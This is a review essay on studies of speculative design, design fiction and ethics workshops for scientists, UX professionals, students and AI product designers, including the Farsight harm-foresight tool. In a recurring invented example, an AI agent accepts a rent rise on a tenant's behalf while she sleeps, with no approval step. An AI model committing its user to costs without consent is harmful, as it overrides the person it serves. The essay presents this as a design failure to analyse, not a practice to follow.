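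*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes two of these studies, in Delft, the Netherlands, and Tempe, Arizona. Schuurbiers worked with four doctoral students in molecular biology, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. Four others served as controls and gave interviews only at the beginning and end.

At a group meeting, Schuurbiers mentioned that people wearing gloves to protect themselves from a harmful chemical sometimes opened cupboards with the outer glove still on. This started an argument about safety rules, including the lab coat rule, which nobody seemed to follow. A few days later, several people were wearing their coats again. One explained that the talk had reminded them of old habits, and that seeing a colleague in a coat had made it easier to put one on.

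This is a real change in behaviour, but it was a return to an existing rule. The deeper conversations had less visible effects. One student had chosen to put a mouse gene in a microorganism instead of a human one, and had discussed only technical reasons with his supervisors. He told Schuurbiers that using human DNA also bothered him morally. Schuurbiers writes that such discussions were valuable mainly because people reflected on their work, rather than because of any changes he could observe in what they did.

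Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried the method inside a company, which makes their study the closest match to Google. Flipse interviewed five researchers at the Dutch firm DSM twelve times each. The researchers were developing a microbe to make a greener version of an industrial product. He added an economic column to the protocol because business reasons influenced so many of their decisions.

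At the beginning, the lead geneticist couldn't name an ethical or social issue in his work, but by the end he could easily name several, including public objections to genetic engineering. The company had stopped him from presenting his results at a conference. He had wanted to present them for the sake of science, but came to see that management would respond better to an argument about sustainability and the market. He later got permission, but Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives, so Flipse's intervention may have contributed to the change.

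Another researcher organised a symposium on communicating research, including its sustainability. Before the study, four of the five considered the interviews an extra task, and afterwards all five considered them part of the job. Google's program was aiming for this kind of change in attitude. But Flipse and colleagues had no comparison group, and the clearest change was in how a scientist persuaded his managers, not in what the company made.

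In the newest study, *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) report on four early-career scientists in Germany. A fifth left after five weeks for lack of time. One participant began redistributing project money within a research group, and another looked for ways to make a product cheaper. A third had thought that talking to the public took time away from research, but by the end promised to take part in an open day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues count that promise as deliberate modulation, but they define the term as an observable change in practice, so it would be safer to call the promise an intention until the open day.

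STIR doesn't necessarily take much more of a participant's time than a Google workshop. Flipse recorded about 60 hours of interviews with five people, or about 12 hours each, roughly the length of a day-and-a-half workshop. STIR takes far more of the visitor's time, and Lange and colleagues thought that placing someone with a team for so long might be impractical in a company. It was possible with five people at DSM, but it would hardly be possible with 1,000.

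The two methods also differ in timing. In a workshop, a team imagines a decision in 2034, while in STIR a visitor asks a researcher about a decision they have to make soon and is still there to see what happens. This may explain why the STIR studies record more changes in behaviour, but the visitors were also looking for such changes every week. Since STIR participants don't work with stories about the future, the STIR results can't show that speculation works. They suggest that some of the benefit of a technomoral scenario might come from an outsider who asks good questions and comes back.

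A company could test this by putting the teams that request a workshop in random order and interviewing them all before the first workshop. Some teams would then get a scenario, others would discuss a current decision for the same length of time, and the rest would wait. After 12 weeks, someone who didn't know which group each team was in could read all their planning documents. Google's program ran only about ten workshops a year, so finding enough teams would have taken several years, but the program lasted that long.

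## Design fiction and UX professionals in technology companies

Richmond Wong asked user experience (UX) professionals what happens to their concerns in their everyday work, where someone else usually decides what goes into the next release. Like the designers at Google's workshops, they often struggled to be heard.

In *Values by Design Imaginaries* (2020), his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, Wong describes using design fiction to invent products that suggested different kinds of privacy harm. In a laboratory, these products prompted people to reflect, so he wanted to know whether anyone in the technology industry used design this way.

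### Twelve people who already cared

*Using Design Fiction Memos to Analyze UX Professionals' Values Work Practices* (Wong, 2021) draws on interviews with 12 people between 2018 and 2020, most of them designers or researchers at large technology companies, and on observations of 12 meetups about ethics and technology design in the San Francisco Bay Area. All 12 interviewees already saw values as part of their job. Wong chose such people because most earlier research had asked how technologists come to notice ethical problems, and he wanted to know what they do after noticing them. The sample therefore can't show how common these concerns are.

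| What the person tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| A lead designer ran an exercise in which colleagues invented harmful *Black Mirror* plots about their products | No product changed, though such exercises sometimes built agreement |
| A senior researcher used bug-tracking software to list features with ethical implications that colleagues had postponed | She has a record that she can bring up again |
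| A user researcher worked on personas showing who has power over whom in a client's workplace | Colleagues were interested, but the company put its resources elsewhere |
| A senior designer kept asking how changes would affect the people using the product | A product manager thanked them, and the next conversation went the same way |
| Two colleagues drafted a letter objecting to work for a client involved in harming migrant families | Management hired an outside contractor to do the work |

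In the last and most discouraging case, a company officer told the two colleagues, in effect, to do their jobs, and said that letting them refuse would "open a can of worms". One of them was relieved that she didn't have to help the client, but she had also wanted the company to acknowledge the human rights problem, and it never did.

In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong sorts such efforts by whether they aim to make room for UX expertise on ethical questions, make values visible to colleagues, or change how the company works. He calls the tactics "soft" because they often depend on the industry's own way of thinking. At one meetup, for instance, a user researcher suggested joining the meetings where managers set the company's objectives and key results, so that ethics could become something they measure.

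A consultant who used to research users for an e-commerce company said that researchers can get a reputation as a "Debbie Downer" because they usually bring bad news. Much of this work is also unpaid and unnoticed by managers.

The lead designer said of the *Black Mirror* exercise, "I haven't actually seen it work." This is one person's experience of a couple of attempts, but people who run speculative exercises inside companies seldom report failures, and this designer had no method to promote.

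### A memo in the form of a story

Researchers who analyse interviews often write memos, short notes that develop an idea about what they have heard. Wong wrote some of his as design fiction. One set takes place at Face/On, an invented company that sells facial recognition. Joanna, a UX researcher there, finds an ethics activity online and emails her team an invitation. The team writes imaginary headlines about the product, alternating good news and bad. Some are about racial bias, and others are about state governments using the system for hiring.

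The discussion goes well, and Joanna asks for money to start a research group with outside academics. Her manager emails back that he likes the idea but the company is spending its resources on another project. Then Kirk, an engineer who attended, texts her to suggest a book club or a chat channel where colleagues can keep talking.

The refusal in the story draws on the unfinished personas, and the exercise draws on the lead designer's account. Wong had designed ethics activities himself, including an early version of the headlines exercise, and the designer's low opinion of such activities surprised him. Writing the story made him consider how his own activity might win over a colleague even if it failed to change a product.

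However, Wong invented Kirk, so the memo about him is not evidence that workshops win over engineers. Wong used the memos to analyse his fieldwork, and the thinking they changed was his own. For another memo, he designed a dashboard that records ethical work. When deciding what a user researcher would enter in it, he wrote down interruptions and rolled eyes. That led him to look in his interviews for the emotional effort of staying pleasant while raising the same problem again. He might have noticed this without the dashboard, since some interviewees had described it quite plainly, but he says the fiction made it clearer to him.

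The fictions also let Wong publish invented emails in place of real ones he couldn't share. He had to sign non-disclosure agreements to enter some of the offices where meetups took place, and several interviewees asked him to leave out details that might identify them.

### Timelines, where participants write the fiction

*Timelines* (Wong and Nguyen, 2021) describes a group activity that others can run. A group chooses a technology and a setting, then lists people and institutions that the technology might affect. Everyone writes good and bad news headlines about it, and the group arranges them on a large triangle that represents time from left to right and widens toward the future. Participants then write social media posts in the voices of the people on their list and discuss the result.

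Wong and Nguyen tried versions of the activity for a year with graduate classes, academic workshops and a university laboratory that studies sensors. Some groups easily wrote headlines about bad events but struggled to write about good ones, so the facilitators learned to ask who an event was good or bad for.

One group consisted of three graduate students in information technology, one of whom had worked as a UX researcher. They chose a webcam that monitors posture at work and in school. They had seen a prototype a few months earlier. They listed more than 30 stakeholders, including chiropractors, school boards and companies that buy data. In their fictional headlines, a factory fires a worker for bad posture, rich and mostly white schools ban the cameras, and grocery workers use their posture data to argue for chairs. In their posts, a health insurer praises the app for spotting depression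 in children, while a parent celebrates a school's ban.

The grocery headline is probably the most useful of these because it shows something the monitored workers could gain, which a list of harms would have missed.

Afterwards, one student compared the webcam to facial recognition and worried most about its effects on poor people of colour. The students also debated whether a user researcher should refuse to support such a product, or learn the risks and try to have the images stored more safely. They had begun to consider how to act on their concerns at work, but none of them was building the webcam, and the comparison with facial recognition suggests that at least one of the concerns was familiar. Wong and Nguyen had permission to use data from only a few participants and draw no conclusions from it.

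A facilitator could easily use Timelines to test whether fiction changes what people notice by collecting participants' lists of worries before and after, along with lists from a comparison group.

Wong and Nguyen doubt that companies will make the activity a regular part of their design process, because there is too little time and money for another step. They suggest that an employee could instead present it as "design thinking", a popular business method that also uses sticky notes, and appeal to colleagues who worry about the company's reputation. This would probably get more people to attend, but some of them may then treat it as a search for bad publicity and easily ignore harms that no journalist would report.

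### Who decides what gets built

Wong's interviews support a serious objection to speculative workshops for designers. If people who already worry about a product can't change it, there seems little point in getting more people to worry. On this view, what a company builds depends on its metrics, deadlines and division of labor, which private reflection doesn't change.

Suppose a designer works for the company whose AI agent accepted a rent rise while Denise, the tenant in the invented leaflet, was asleep. After reading the leaflet, the designer wants the agent to ask before it accepts any recurring cost. But her team's target for the quarter is the share of deals the agent completes without interrupting the user, so each question would count against the team, and the release is three weeks away. She is responsible for the screens, so she can rewrite the message Denise sees in the morning,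 but another team decides when the agent may accept an offer, and reading a second leaflet would not change that.

Real companies divide up the work in similar ways. *From the "Vacuum Chamber"*, a University of Maryland thesis, draws on three months of observation and 18 interviews at a large Chinese e-commerce company. It found that the company developed software in fixed stages, which split UX work into specialised tasks, and designers lost control over the user's experience as a whole.

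In *The Turn to Practice in Design Ethics*, Öz, Dindler and Lindberg (2025) review studies from HCI and design and find a shift from fixed, abstract principles towards ethics as part of everyday design work. They note that organisations, technologies, and people's own skills and emotions all affect how people deal with ethical questions. If ethical problems mostly come up during ordinary work, a day-long workshop away from that work is at a disadvantage in addressing them.

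The objection can go too far, though, because people choose the metrics. Someone at the agent company decided to count uninterrupted deals, and that person could read the leaflet too. It isn't enough for designers to reflect, so a company has a reason to invite whoever sets the targets. Even that may fail. The officer in Wong's study had heard the objection to the client but was mainly worried about setting a precedent.

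### What speculation might add

Wong is more hopeful than his interviews might suggest. He argues that soft tactics can still lead to change, and that design activities may be more useful for finding allies than for improving a particular product. The lead designer who had given up on the *Black Mirror* exercise as a design tool made the same point, saying that designers have little power by themselves and need everyone with a stake in the decision to be on board.

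At the agent company, this might begin with a leaflet that an engineer and the head of customer support have both read. The designer then only has to ask what would happen to Denise. The head of support expects to take the angry calls, so she has her own reason to want an approval step. The three of them could propose a different target, such as the share of deals that users are still happy with a week later. A complaint from a real tenant would probably be more persuasive than the leaflet, but there won't be any before the release.

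This seems to be the best case for using speculation inside a company, but the evidence for it is thin. It is mostly the lead designer's remark and Wong's interpretation of it. The senior designer's experience suggests otherwise, since a grateful product manager needed the same explanation again the next time. Sympathy in a meeting doesn't last unless someone writes the concern down, so the list kept in bug-tracking software is a good idea. A team could add concerns from a workshop to a similar list, and a researcher could check a year later how many had led to a change.

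Companies can also adopt the language for their own purposes. Wong recalls showing his speculative designs to people who did not recognise them as criticism, and he worries that someone could use such work to promote the things it questions. As one remedy, he suggests making speculative work with and for particular groups rather than for the general public.

### Newer studies of practitioners

Wong finished his interviews before chatbots became common, but the 2026 review of responsible AI in industry suggests the obstacles remain. Three newer projects show what practitioners say when researchers give them a fiction to discuss or act out.

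For *Between Lines*, a master's thesis in design at the University of Washington, Olson made four short films about apps that use a person's location to make recommendations. Olson showed them to 11 people in separate interviews. Five worked in the technology industry, three were researchers, and the others were an artist, a community activist and a city attorney.

In one film, a map app guides a waitress home by a route that supposedly avoids homeless people. A lead software developer at a start-up thought an app like that "would be really cool". In another film, a woman visits the place where her husband killed himself, and for the next week her phone keeps routing her past it and showing her ads for online therapy. The same developer, who had lost a friend to suicide, found this "gross" but also said it was simply what happens once people hand over their information.

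Many of the others were fatalistic too. They expected surveillance to increase whatever they did, and often described regulation as the only hope. Olson reports that participants recognised some responsibility but talked themselves out of acting on it, often because they expected any action to turn out badly.

This casts some doubt on the idea that a vivid picture of a harmful future makes people want to prevent it. The films held people's attention and brought out strong feelings, but afterward viewers still thought they could do very little. They may have been right, given what Wong's interviewees went through. The films could also have made them more fatalistic, since everyone watched four bleak futures in a row, but Olson didn't record how fatalistic they were beforehand.

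*You are doing it wrong* (Rattay, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, includes a role-play that Rattay developed with eleven colleagues for people who build or study sensor networks. Players act out everyday life in a future where sensors help people care for one another, and they run into conflicting needs and the limits of the technology. Rattay considers the role-play a productive way to challenge what practitioners assume about the future.

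Rattay also followed a team for a longer period while it tried to fit ethics toolkits into its technical work. She describes the effect on developers as moral stress, a concept she takes partly from research on nurses. She concludes that anyone who gets practitioners to think about ethics also has to deal with how they feel afterwards. Her findings and the tiring politeness that Wong describes suggest that a workshop can do some harm. If it makes an engineer more sensitive to a problem but gives her no way to act on it, she may just be unhappier at work.

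Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, is a useful comparison because volunteers do much of the work and often have no manager to overrule them. In *What If We Work Together?*, Hozhabri Nezhad, Guo and Cheng (2026) studied why designers so rarely take part. They focused on how projects treat designers, not on AI. After analysing 65 forum posts and 652 comments, they invented two societies that value design. In Husia, people share everything and nobody gets personal credit. In Reetar, people earn reputation points, which determine their status and which they can permanently lose.

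Seven designers and five developers each took part in a two-hour session. They first talked about their own values, then read about both societies and watched a storyboard of each. A developer disliked Husia because someone who worked a hundred hours in a week would look the same as someone who did nothing. A designer liked the idea of a credit system that includes designers but, after reading about Reetar, pointed out that people start working for the measure itself.

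Participants then suggested practical changes, including a single person in charge of design on each project, better introductions for new designers, and tools for merging changes to design files as programmers merge code. None of the newer studies got closer to a changed product. One designer also borrowed a term from the fiction as shorthand for an argument about power. The designer argued that a large foundation should invest in usability, saying, "We need somebody with big RP!", meaning reputation points.

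The fiction may not explain all of the participants' suggestions. The 12 participants came through open-source communities and referrals, and most had contributed for more than three years. Two hours of questions about designers would probably have produced some of the same suggestions without Husia or Reetar. Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues recorded only immediate reactions and call for research on the longer-term effects.

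Following up would be easier here than in a company, because open-source projects usually keep their tasks, discussions and changes in public. A researcher could check six months later whether any of the projects these people work on had appointed a design lead or rewritten its introduction for newcomers.

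## Students who write dark futures for technology

Wong interviewed UX professionals who already had products, deadlines and managers. Casey Fiesler, a lawyer and science fiction writer who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, tries to reach people before they start such jobs. In her Black Mirror Writers' Room, students invent an episode of *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong, and then work out how to prevent it from happening.

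### An episode in one class

Fiesler described the exercise in 2018 in How We Get To Next's *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*. She puts students into small groups and gives each an issue from the course, such as algorithmic bias or online harassment. Each group pushes an existing technology one step further, then decides what could go wrong and whose story would show it best. According to Mozilla's *The Black Mirror Writers' Room*, which describes a session Fiesler led, the students finish with a plot summary that looks like the listing for a real episode, so that they can share it widely.

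One idea from her classes began with fairly harmless-sounding software that infers from people's social media posts that they are ill and sends them medicine. It becomes an episode when the software is designed only to make a profit, and uses how depressed someone seems to calculate whether an ad for antidepressants or one for heroin is more likely to make a sale.

Fiesler then asks how to avoid that future. She thinks calling for a law is too easy, so she pushes students to say what the people who build the software could do. For the medicine episode, a student might suggest keeping any guess about a customer's mood out of the system that chooses advertisements, which an engineer could propose at work the next day. Fiesler also asks for "Light Mirror" plots, in which technology makes life better, though she admits these tend to be less compelling.

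George Mason University's class plan *The Black Mirror Writer's Room* gives students about ten minutes to think alone, then half an hour each for group discussion, writing and pitching. It sets aside no separate time for how to prevent the disasters they imagine, so a class that runs late could easily end before students get to that.

### What twelve teachers said

Dozens of instructors have used the exercise. For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022), Klassen interviewed 12 university instructors, two of whom had invented similar exercises. Klassen asked how the sessions had gone, how students seemed to experience them, what had been difficult, and whether speculation was a useful skill outside the classroom. Klassen and Fiesler did not survey students or report class sizes, so the number of students the answers describe is unknown.

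The instructors mostly liked the exercise and said their students did too. One who taught machine learning was glad to bring up ethics without having to lecture about it. Neil Ernst, at the University of Victoria in Canada, said that some students who just wanted to improve an algorithm and move on became "at least a little bit more aware" of its wider effects.

Klassen and Fiesler found these instructors through social media and a public document where people recorded that they had used the exercise. Instructors who tried it once and disliked it would be less likely to appear in either place. Fiesler, who invented the exercise, also helped analyse the interviews.

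In Robin Brewer's accessibility class at the University of Michigan, students imagined an autistic applicant who fails to impress an AI interviewer because they don't make eye contact, which in effect bars them from any future job. The students had just read about AI and hiring, so the story doesn't show that students can spot a problem nobody has taught them about. Several instructors valued the exercise because it helped students combine what they had learned.

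Some instructors worried about whose future students imagine. Morgan Ames, who teaches at Berkeley and was a user experience designer, said that in similar exercises at work people almost always pictured a middle-class white user. None of the episodes instructors described in detail involved race, though some involved gender. Ernst was wary of asking a class to imagine secret police with facial recognition when some students might come from places where that already happens. Prado and Oliveira had made much the same complaint about speculative designers.

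Klassen has since run the exercise with Black women and femmes (Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler, 2026, *Putting the ''Black'' in Black Mirror*). The participants wrote episodes about survival and resistance, and used them to imagine better technology as well as to criticise what exists. Changing who writes may therefore widen the range of stories more than changing the instructions would.

Teachers can also publish what students write. *What Would You Do?* (Baumer, Berrill and colleagues, 2018) presents five short design fictions about ethical issues in computing, each with a statement by its author. Baumer and his co-authors selected the pieces, so readers can see what the method can produce but not what most of a class would write.

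### When ChatGPT writes the disaster

The instructors in Klassen and Fiesler's study taught before ChatGPT was released. Students can now have a chatbot write a dark future in seconds, and Brazilian researchers published two studies in 2025 of students who did this.

In *Speculative Design as a Post-Phenomenological Practice*, Loutfi and Siqueira describe a workshop of about five hours over two days, with 38 information systems students in 12 groups. Each group chose a kind of platform, such as dating or betting apps, and mapped the people and systems involved. The students used ChatGPT to project what the platform might become in five to ten years. They then designed a technology to prevent the worst of these outcomes and used ChatGPT to help write a story about life with that technology.

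Finally, the groups examined the results with the Technological Mediation Cards, which Loutfi had developed with colleagues. The cards cover seven relations between people and technology, taken from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. For example, a device can extend the body, interpret the world for its user, or seem like another person.

At first many students accepted what ChatGPT wrote because it looked complete. Some called an idea impossible, but few criticized it beyond that. When they began using the cards, they found problems that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned. One group had proposed CurateAI, a service that would recommend short videos more ethically, and noticed that it could still steer what its users believed and felt. Another compared its emotionally responsive streaming service to a device that releases controlled doses of medicine.

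Loutfi and Siqueira describe this as a move from passive acceptance to a critical, selective attitude. That is plausible, but they judged it after running the workshop themselves, and they analyse only two of the 12 groups in detail. The cards also came last and asked for criticism, so a blank sheet headed "What could this do to people?" might have worked as well. Even with the cards, no student asked whose ideas of the future ChatGPT had learned from, which Loutfi and Siqueira regard as a risk.

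The students said they felt less involved while ChatGPT was producing the solutions and stories, and would have liked more time with the cards. It might therefore be better for students to invent the future themselves before using ChatGPT.

*Students’ Perceptions of Speculative Design with Generative AI in Creating Futuristic Narratives* describes a shorter workshop that Loutfi, Tibau and colleagues ran for 17 volunteers from fields including law, nursing and tourism. In two hours, two groups mapped a current situation and traced where its trends might lead. They then used a tool to help write prompts for ChatGPT, which proposed a solution and told a story from the point of view of a person or thing involved. The students listed who would be responsible for each consequence, then discussed the workshop in a focus group.

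One participant called the solution "very dystopian, not practical" and "Black Mirror-ish". A law student liked the fake news result enough to email it home to use in research. Many said they meant to use speculative design in their studies or work, but Loutfi and colleagues report no dates or definite plans.

One focus group question was in what ways the workshop had encouraged participants to reflect on ethics, which assumes that it had. Loutfi and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may already have been interested and may have wanted to please. They say anonymous data collection reduced the desire to please, but the students were talking to the evaluator in front of one another, and representatives spoke for each group.

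*Ethics of Justice and Ethics of Care* depends less on what students thought of the exercise. In it, Kiani, Kang and colleagues (2026) analysed stories by 19 students in a required IT ethics course at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Andrea Grover, one of the 12 instructors Klassen had interviewed, taught the course. Each student wrote three stories of about 1,000 words.

| Week | Topic | Use of generative AI | Preparation in class |
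|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Facial recognition | Banned | Warm-up exercises in creativity and role-play |
| 6 | Humanoid robots | Allowed, without advice | None |
| 7 | AI and human jobs | Allowed, with instruction | Guided exercises with ChatGPT |

Kiani and colleagues looked for 12 ethical principles in the stories, six from an ethics of justice, such as autonomy and universal rules, and six from an ethics of care, such as emotion and vulnerability. When students could use AI without advice, they spent less time writing, were just as satisfied, and often handed in nearly identical plots. Their stories also covered fewer justice principles. After the guided exercises, the plots varied much more, and the range of justice principles recovered, but only to about its level when AI was banned. The range of care principles was wider than in the first stories.

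The topics could explain some of this, since a story about humanoid robots lends itself to the familiar plot in which the robot has feelings. The second assignment was also the only one without preparation in class, which might have narrowed the range of stories regardless of the rule on AI. Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what caused the differences.

It is also hard to know whether the ethics the researchers counted were the students' own. One student admitted that ChatGPT had written most of their story, so we can learn little about that student from a wide range of principles in the story. The researchers also used ChatGPT to pick out the main themes to code, though one of them read every story to check.

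### Foresight or pessimism

A teacher who keeps asking for disasters may train students to expect them. Olson's viewers, who watched four bleak films about location apps, mostly thought they could do nothing about surveillance. Some teachers do want more scepticism. *Black Mirror Pedagogy* presents two activities that use dystopian fiction to develop "technoskeptical imaginations". But being sceptical about everything does not make an engineer much better at foresight, which would mean noticing more kinds of consequence, good as well as bad, and judging which are likely.

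The best evidence on noticing comes from a controlled experiment. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university participants to fill in a form describing the uses, benefits and harms of a healthcare AI system. One group filled it in straight away. Another first read short AI-written stories about benefits and harms, and a third first read such stories and discussed them with AI characters playing experts.

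Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms into 17 types. In the control group, which read no stories, 79% of the answers fell into three types: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The researchers compared the groups using entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. The control group's entropy was equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5 types, compared with about 8 for the group that read stories and about 13 for the group that also discussed them.

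Stories that included good outcomes also made people's ideas about benefits more varied, from the equivalent of about 5 types to about 15, out of 18. This somewhat eases the worry about pessimism and is a good argument for Light Mirror.

Some of the gain that Zhao and colleagues measured may come from extra thinking, because the control group filled in the form without spending any extra time on the subject. Participants may also have repeated harms they had just read about. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, and a wider spread of harms could include some that are very unlikely. The study measured only the immediate effect, and its participants read stories, whereas Fiesler's students write them.

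Some instructors in the 2022 study saw little gloom among their students, who joked and giggled even about serious subjects. Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths in London thought his students' many stories about work expressed anxiety about their own prospects, an anxiety they presumably had before the class. Still, Grover wanted more discussion of how to protect people and create good outcomes, and another instructor regretted not holding a longer discussion afterwards.

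None of these researchers measured whether students left feeling more or less able to change anything. A teacher could find out by asking students, before and after the class, what a junior engineer could do about the problem. Shorter answers afterward would suggest the exercise had done harm by making students feel less able to act.

### After the course

Most classroom evidence shows only that students named concerns, some of which may have been new to them. In one case, however, a student project changed. Betten, Rerimassie and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation*, followed seven teams in the 2014 iGEM competition, in which students engineer microbes to do something useful. Two of the researchers coached the teams for about five months as they wrote realistic accounts of how people would use their inventions and short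 fictional vignettes about the moral consequences.

A student team from Darmstadt wanted to use bacteria to make a dye for cheap solar cells for parts of Africa without reliable electricity. The students took Senegal as their example and realised that somebody would have to ship the dye there, which would be easier and cheaper if it were a powder. They redesigned their bacteria to produce a different dye. Betten and colleagues say the scenario work partly led to the change.

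The students did change a project decision, but the change concerned transport and came from the practical scenario, so it doesn't show that a dark story would have had the same effect. The competition also rewards teams for using outside views in their designs, which gave the students a reason to emphasise the connection. They also had an advantage over Fiesler's students because they were working on their own invention and could still change it. Several said they would have given the scenarios less attention without the coaching.

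Students without a project of their own may not see what a story has to do with them. Andersson and Brodin (2026), in *Untold Stories of Future Engineers*, studied nine engineering students in Sweden who took an elective ethics course built around fiction, taught by a literary scholar. The students thought about human behaviour and about technology's effects on society, but they rarely connected either to their future profession. Fiesler's question about what technologists can do seems designed to make that connection, which is another reason not to drop it when class time runs short.

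Nobody appears to have followed students from any of these classes into their jobs. Betten and colleagues interviewed the teams a few weeks after the competition, and Loutfi and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research. Klassen and Fiesler concede that it may be too much to expect one session to affect students deeply or permanently.

Testing whether these assignments have a lasting effect would not be very difficult. *Creative Anticipatory Ethical Reasoning with Scenario Analysis and Design Fiction* describes two versions of a speculative assignment that teachers tried in five sections of a course required of science and engineering students. A university could choose at random which sections write a speculative episode and which spend the same time on a real case. Two years after graduation, a researcher could ask everyone when they last raised a concern about a product, and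 whether they still had the email in which they raised it. Even if a manager had ignored the concern, raising it would be evidence that the class had worked.

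## Tests at the moment an AI product is first sketched

Students in Fiesler's exercise mostly write about products they will never build. A working designer sketching a new AI product can still change almost anything about it, and researchers can watch her do it.

### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, May 2026) describes a study that asked 18 designers to imagine the world three years ahead and invent an AI technology to help other designers. Each designer picked one of ten values, such as autonomy, privacy or trust, and tried to build the idea around it. They had 20 minutes, used whichever AI tools they liked, and talked aloud as they sketched. Each was then interviewed for 45 minutes.

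The designers typed the value they had chosen into a tool such as ChatGPT, which turned it into suggested features. They then had to decide whether those features still matched what they had in mind. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to make their value concrete, and going back and forth with the tool sometimes helped. One designer, who had chosen creativity, rewrote the prompt several times and realised that they meant the ability to connect distant ideas.

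The tools also influenced the designers' ideas. Most chose to design for efficiency, which chatbots handle easily, and many of their sketches show similar software that automates a workflow or sorts tasks by priority. Those who chose values such as creativity or sustainability rejected more suggestions and found it harder to finish. Thirteen of the 18 designers accepted ideas too early because the ideas sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. The students who used ChatGPT to write future scenarios had similar trouble, but these designers were professionals with at least two years' experience.

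Designers recognised harms mainly by feeling uneasy. One thought the AI's version of user control created "the appearance of choice without real agency", but couldn't say exactly why. Another wondered whether letting ChatGPT make too many decisions about a product would lead to a product that makes too many decisions for its users. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues conclude that designers are better at noticing what could go wrong than at describing what success would look like.

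The designers didn't mention some problems in their sketches. A tool for making products more sustainable would probably need continual data collection and retraining, but its designer didn't address the computing this would take. A concept based on autonomy checks design work against an organisation's standards and includes no visible way to overrule it. Another moves work between devices automatically, without a person checking it at any point. The designer of this last concept specialises in speculative design, which is slightly discouraging, although one person is not enough to draw a conclusion from.

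Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues don't claim that the designers failed to think of these things, since a 20-minute sketch leaves a lot out. They suspect that working with a single value hid its conflicts with other values. The designers were also reacting to suggestions, which may have made it easier to feel uneasy about a bad idea on the screen than to notice that a button was missing.

If that is right, a story might help, because it can follow someone to the moment when they need the button. Denise, the tenant in the invented leaflet, finds out that her agent has no approval step when she wakes up to a higher rent. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues didn't test a story. They also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how many of the gaps came from the tools.

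### Cards without AI

Sinlapanuntakul and other colleagues proposed a remedy in a companion paper the same month, *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*. They chose not to use AI in the toolkit so that designers would make the judgements themselves. It has a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast or detect, and the 24 Value-Harm Cards. The third part, the Value-Tension Map, is a blank grid where designers put one value on each axis and then decide where their product idea belongs.

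Thirty designers watched videos of an early version and rated it 6.47 on a seven-point scale for usefulness, but 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Most didn't want to leave their usual software for a separate website. Many also disliked the sliders for scoring each value, and one asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust. The team removed the sliders, added the map and moved everything to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

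Twelve designers then used the new version for about 45 minutes each. One was designing software for students that would suggest a break when it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to another card, the designer decided that the software took the choice away from the student, and restructured the idea. Another had planned a neighbourhood feed personalised for each resident. The map led them to question whether people who each see a different neighbourhood are living together, so they added a feed that everyone shares.

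These are substantial changes to a design, but the products existed only for the session. The changes are hard to attribute to the cards, because the study had no comparison group and the instructions already asked designers to focus on values such as autonomy and well-being. The designers were also explaining their thinking to an interviewer, which often makes people reconsider.

Designers who encountered harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for the others. The paper gives no group sizes or statistical test, and the designers could use the parts in any order, so the more reflective ones may have used the harm cards sooner. The figures are also odd, because if each person made a whole number of revisions, no group of 12 or fewer could have an average that rounds to 3.26 or 1.84. Either the team counted in some other way or there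 is a mistake.

### Farsight

*Farsight*, an older paper by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), reports the closest thing to a controlled test of early foresight. It describes a tool they built at Google for people writing prompts for AI applications. When they interviewed ten Google employees beforehand, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing a prompt.

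Farsight sits inside the software where people write prompts, and has three layers:

- A small symbol shows how closely the prompt resembles any of more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures.
- A click opens a sidebar with the most similar reports, along with AI-written examples of how people might use the application and what harm might follow. It sorts the uses into intended, high-stakes and misuse.
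- Another click opens a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people each use affects, then to the harms. The user can edit, delete or add to any branch.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with Rosa, an overworked English teacher who is prototyping an app that gives feedback on essays. Farsight suggests that students may feel they aren't getting personal feedback. Rosa adds that checking the AI's comments might take longer than marking the essays herself, and she drops the project. Rosa is fictional, and no one else in the paper abandons a product.

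For the experiment, 42 Google employees listed harms for a series of AI features while thinking aloud.

| Task | AI feature | Time limit | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Email summariser | 10 minutes | None |
| With a tool | Detector of toxic text | 25 minutes | Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide |
| After | Article summariser | 10 minutes | None |
| Extra, for 28 people | Maths tutor | 25 minutes | A different tool from the list |

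Farsight Lite has the symbol and the sidebar but no tree. The written guide combined a Microsoft exercise with a published list of 20 types of harm. Wang and colleagues assigned people at random, as far as their schedules allowed, so that 14 started with each tool. Only some people did the extra task, so there were six conditions in all.

The most useful comparison is between the two tasks people did without help. People listed an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before, 3.00 more after Farsight Lite, and 0.14 fewer after the guide. This is good evidence that a short session can help people name more concerns by themselves. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero and didn't report a direct test between the groups, but the gap is wide enough that such a test would probably have found a difference.

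They also write that the full version did better than Lite on every measure. But Lite did slightly better on this one, so the tree may not be necessary.

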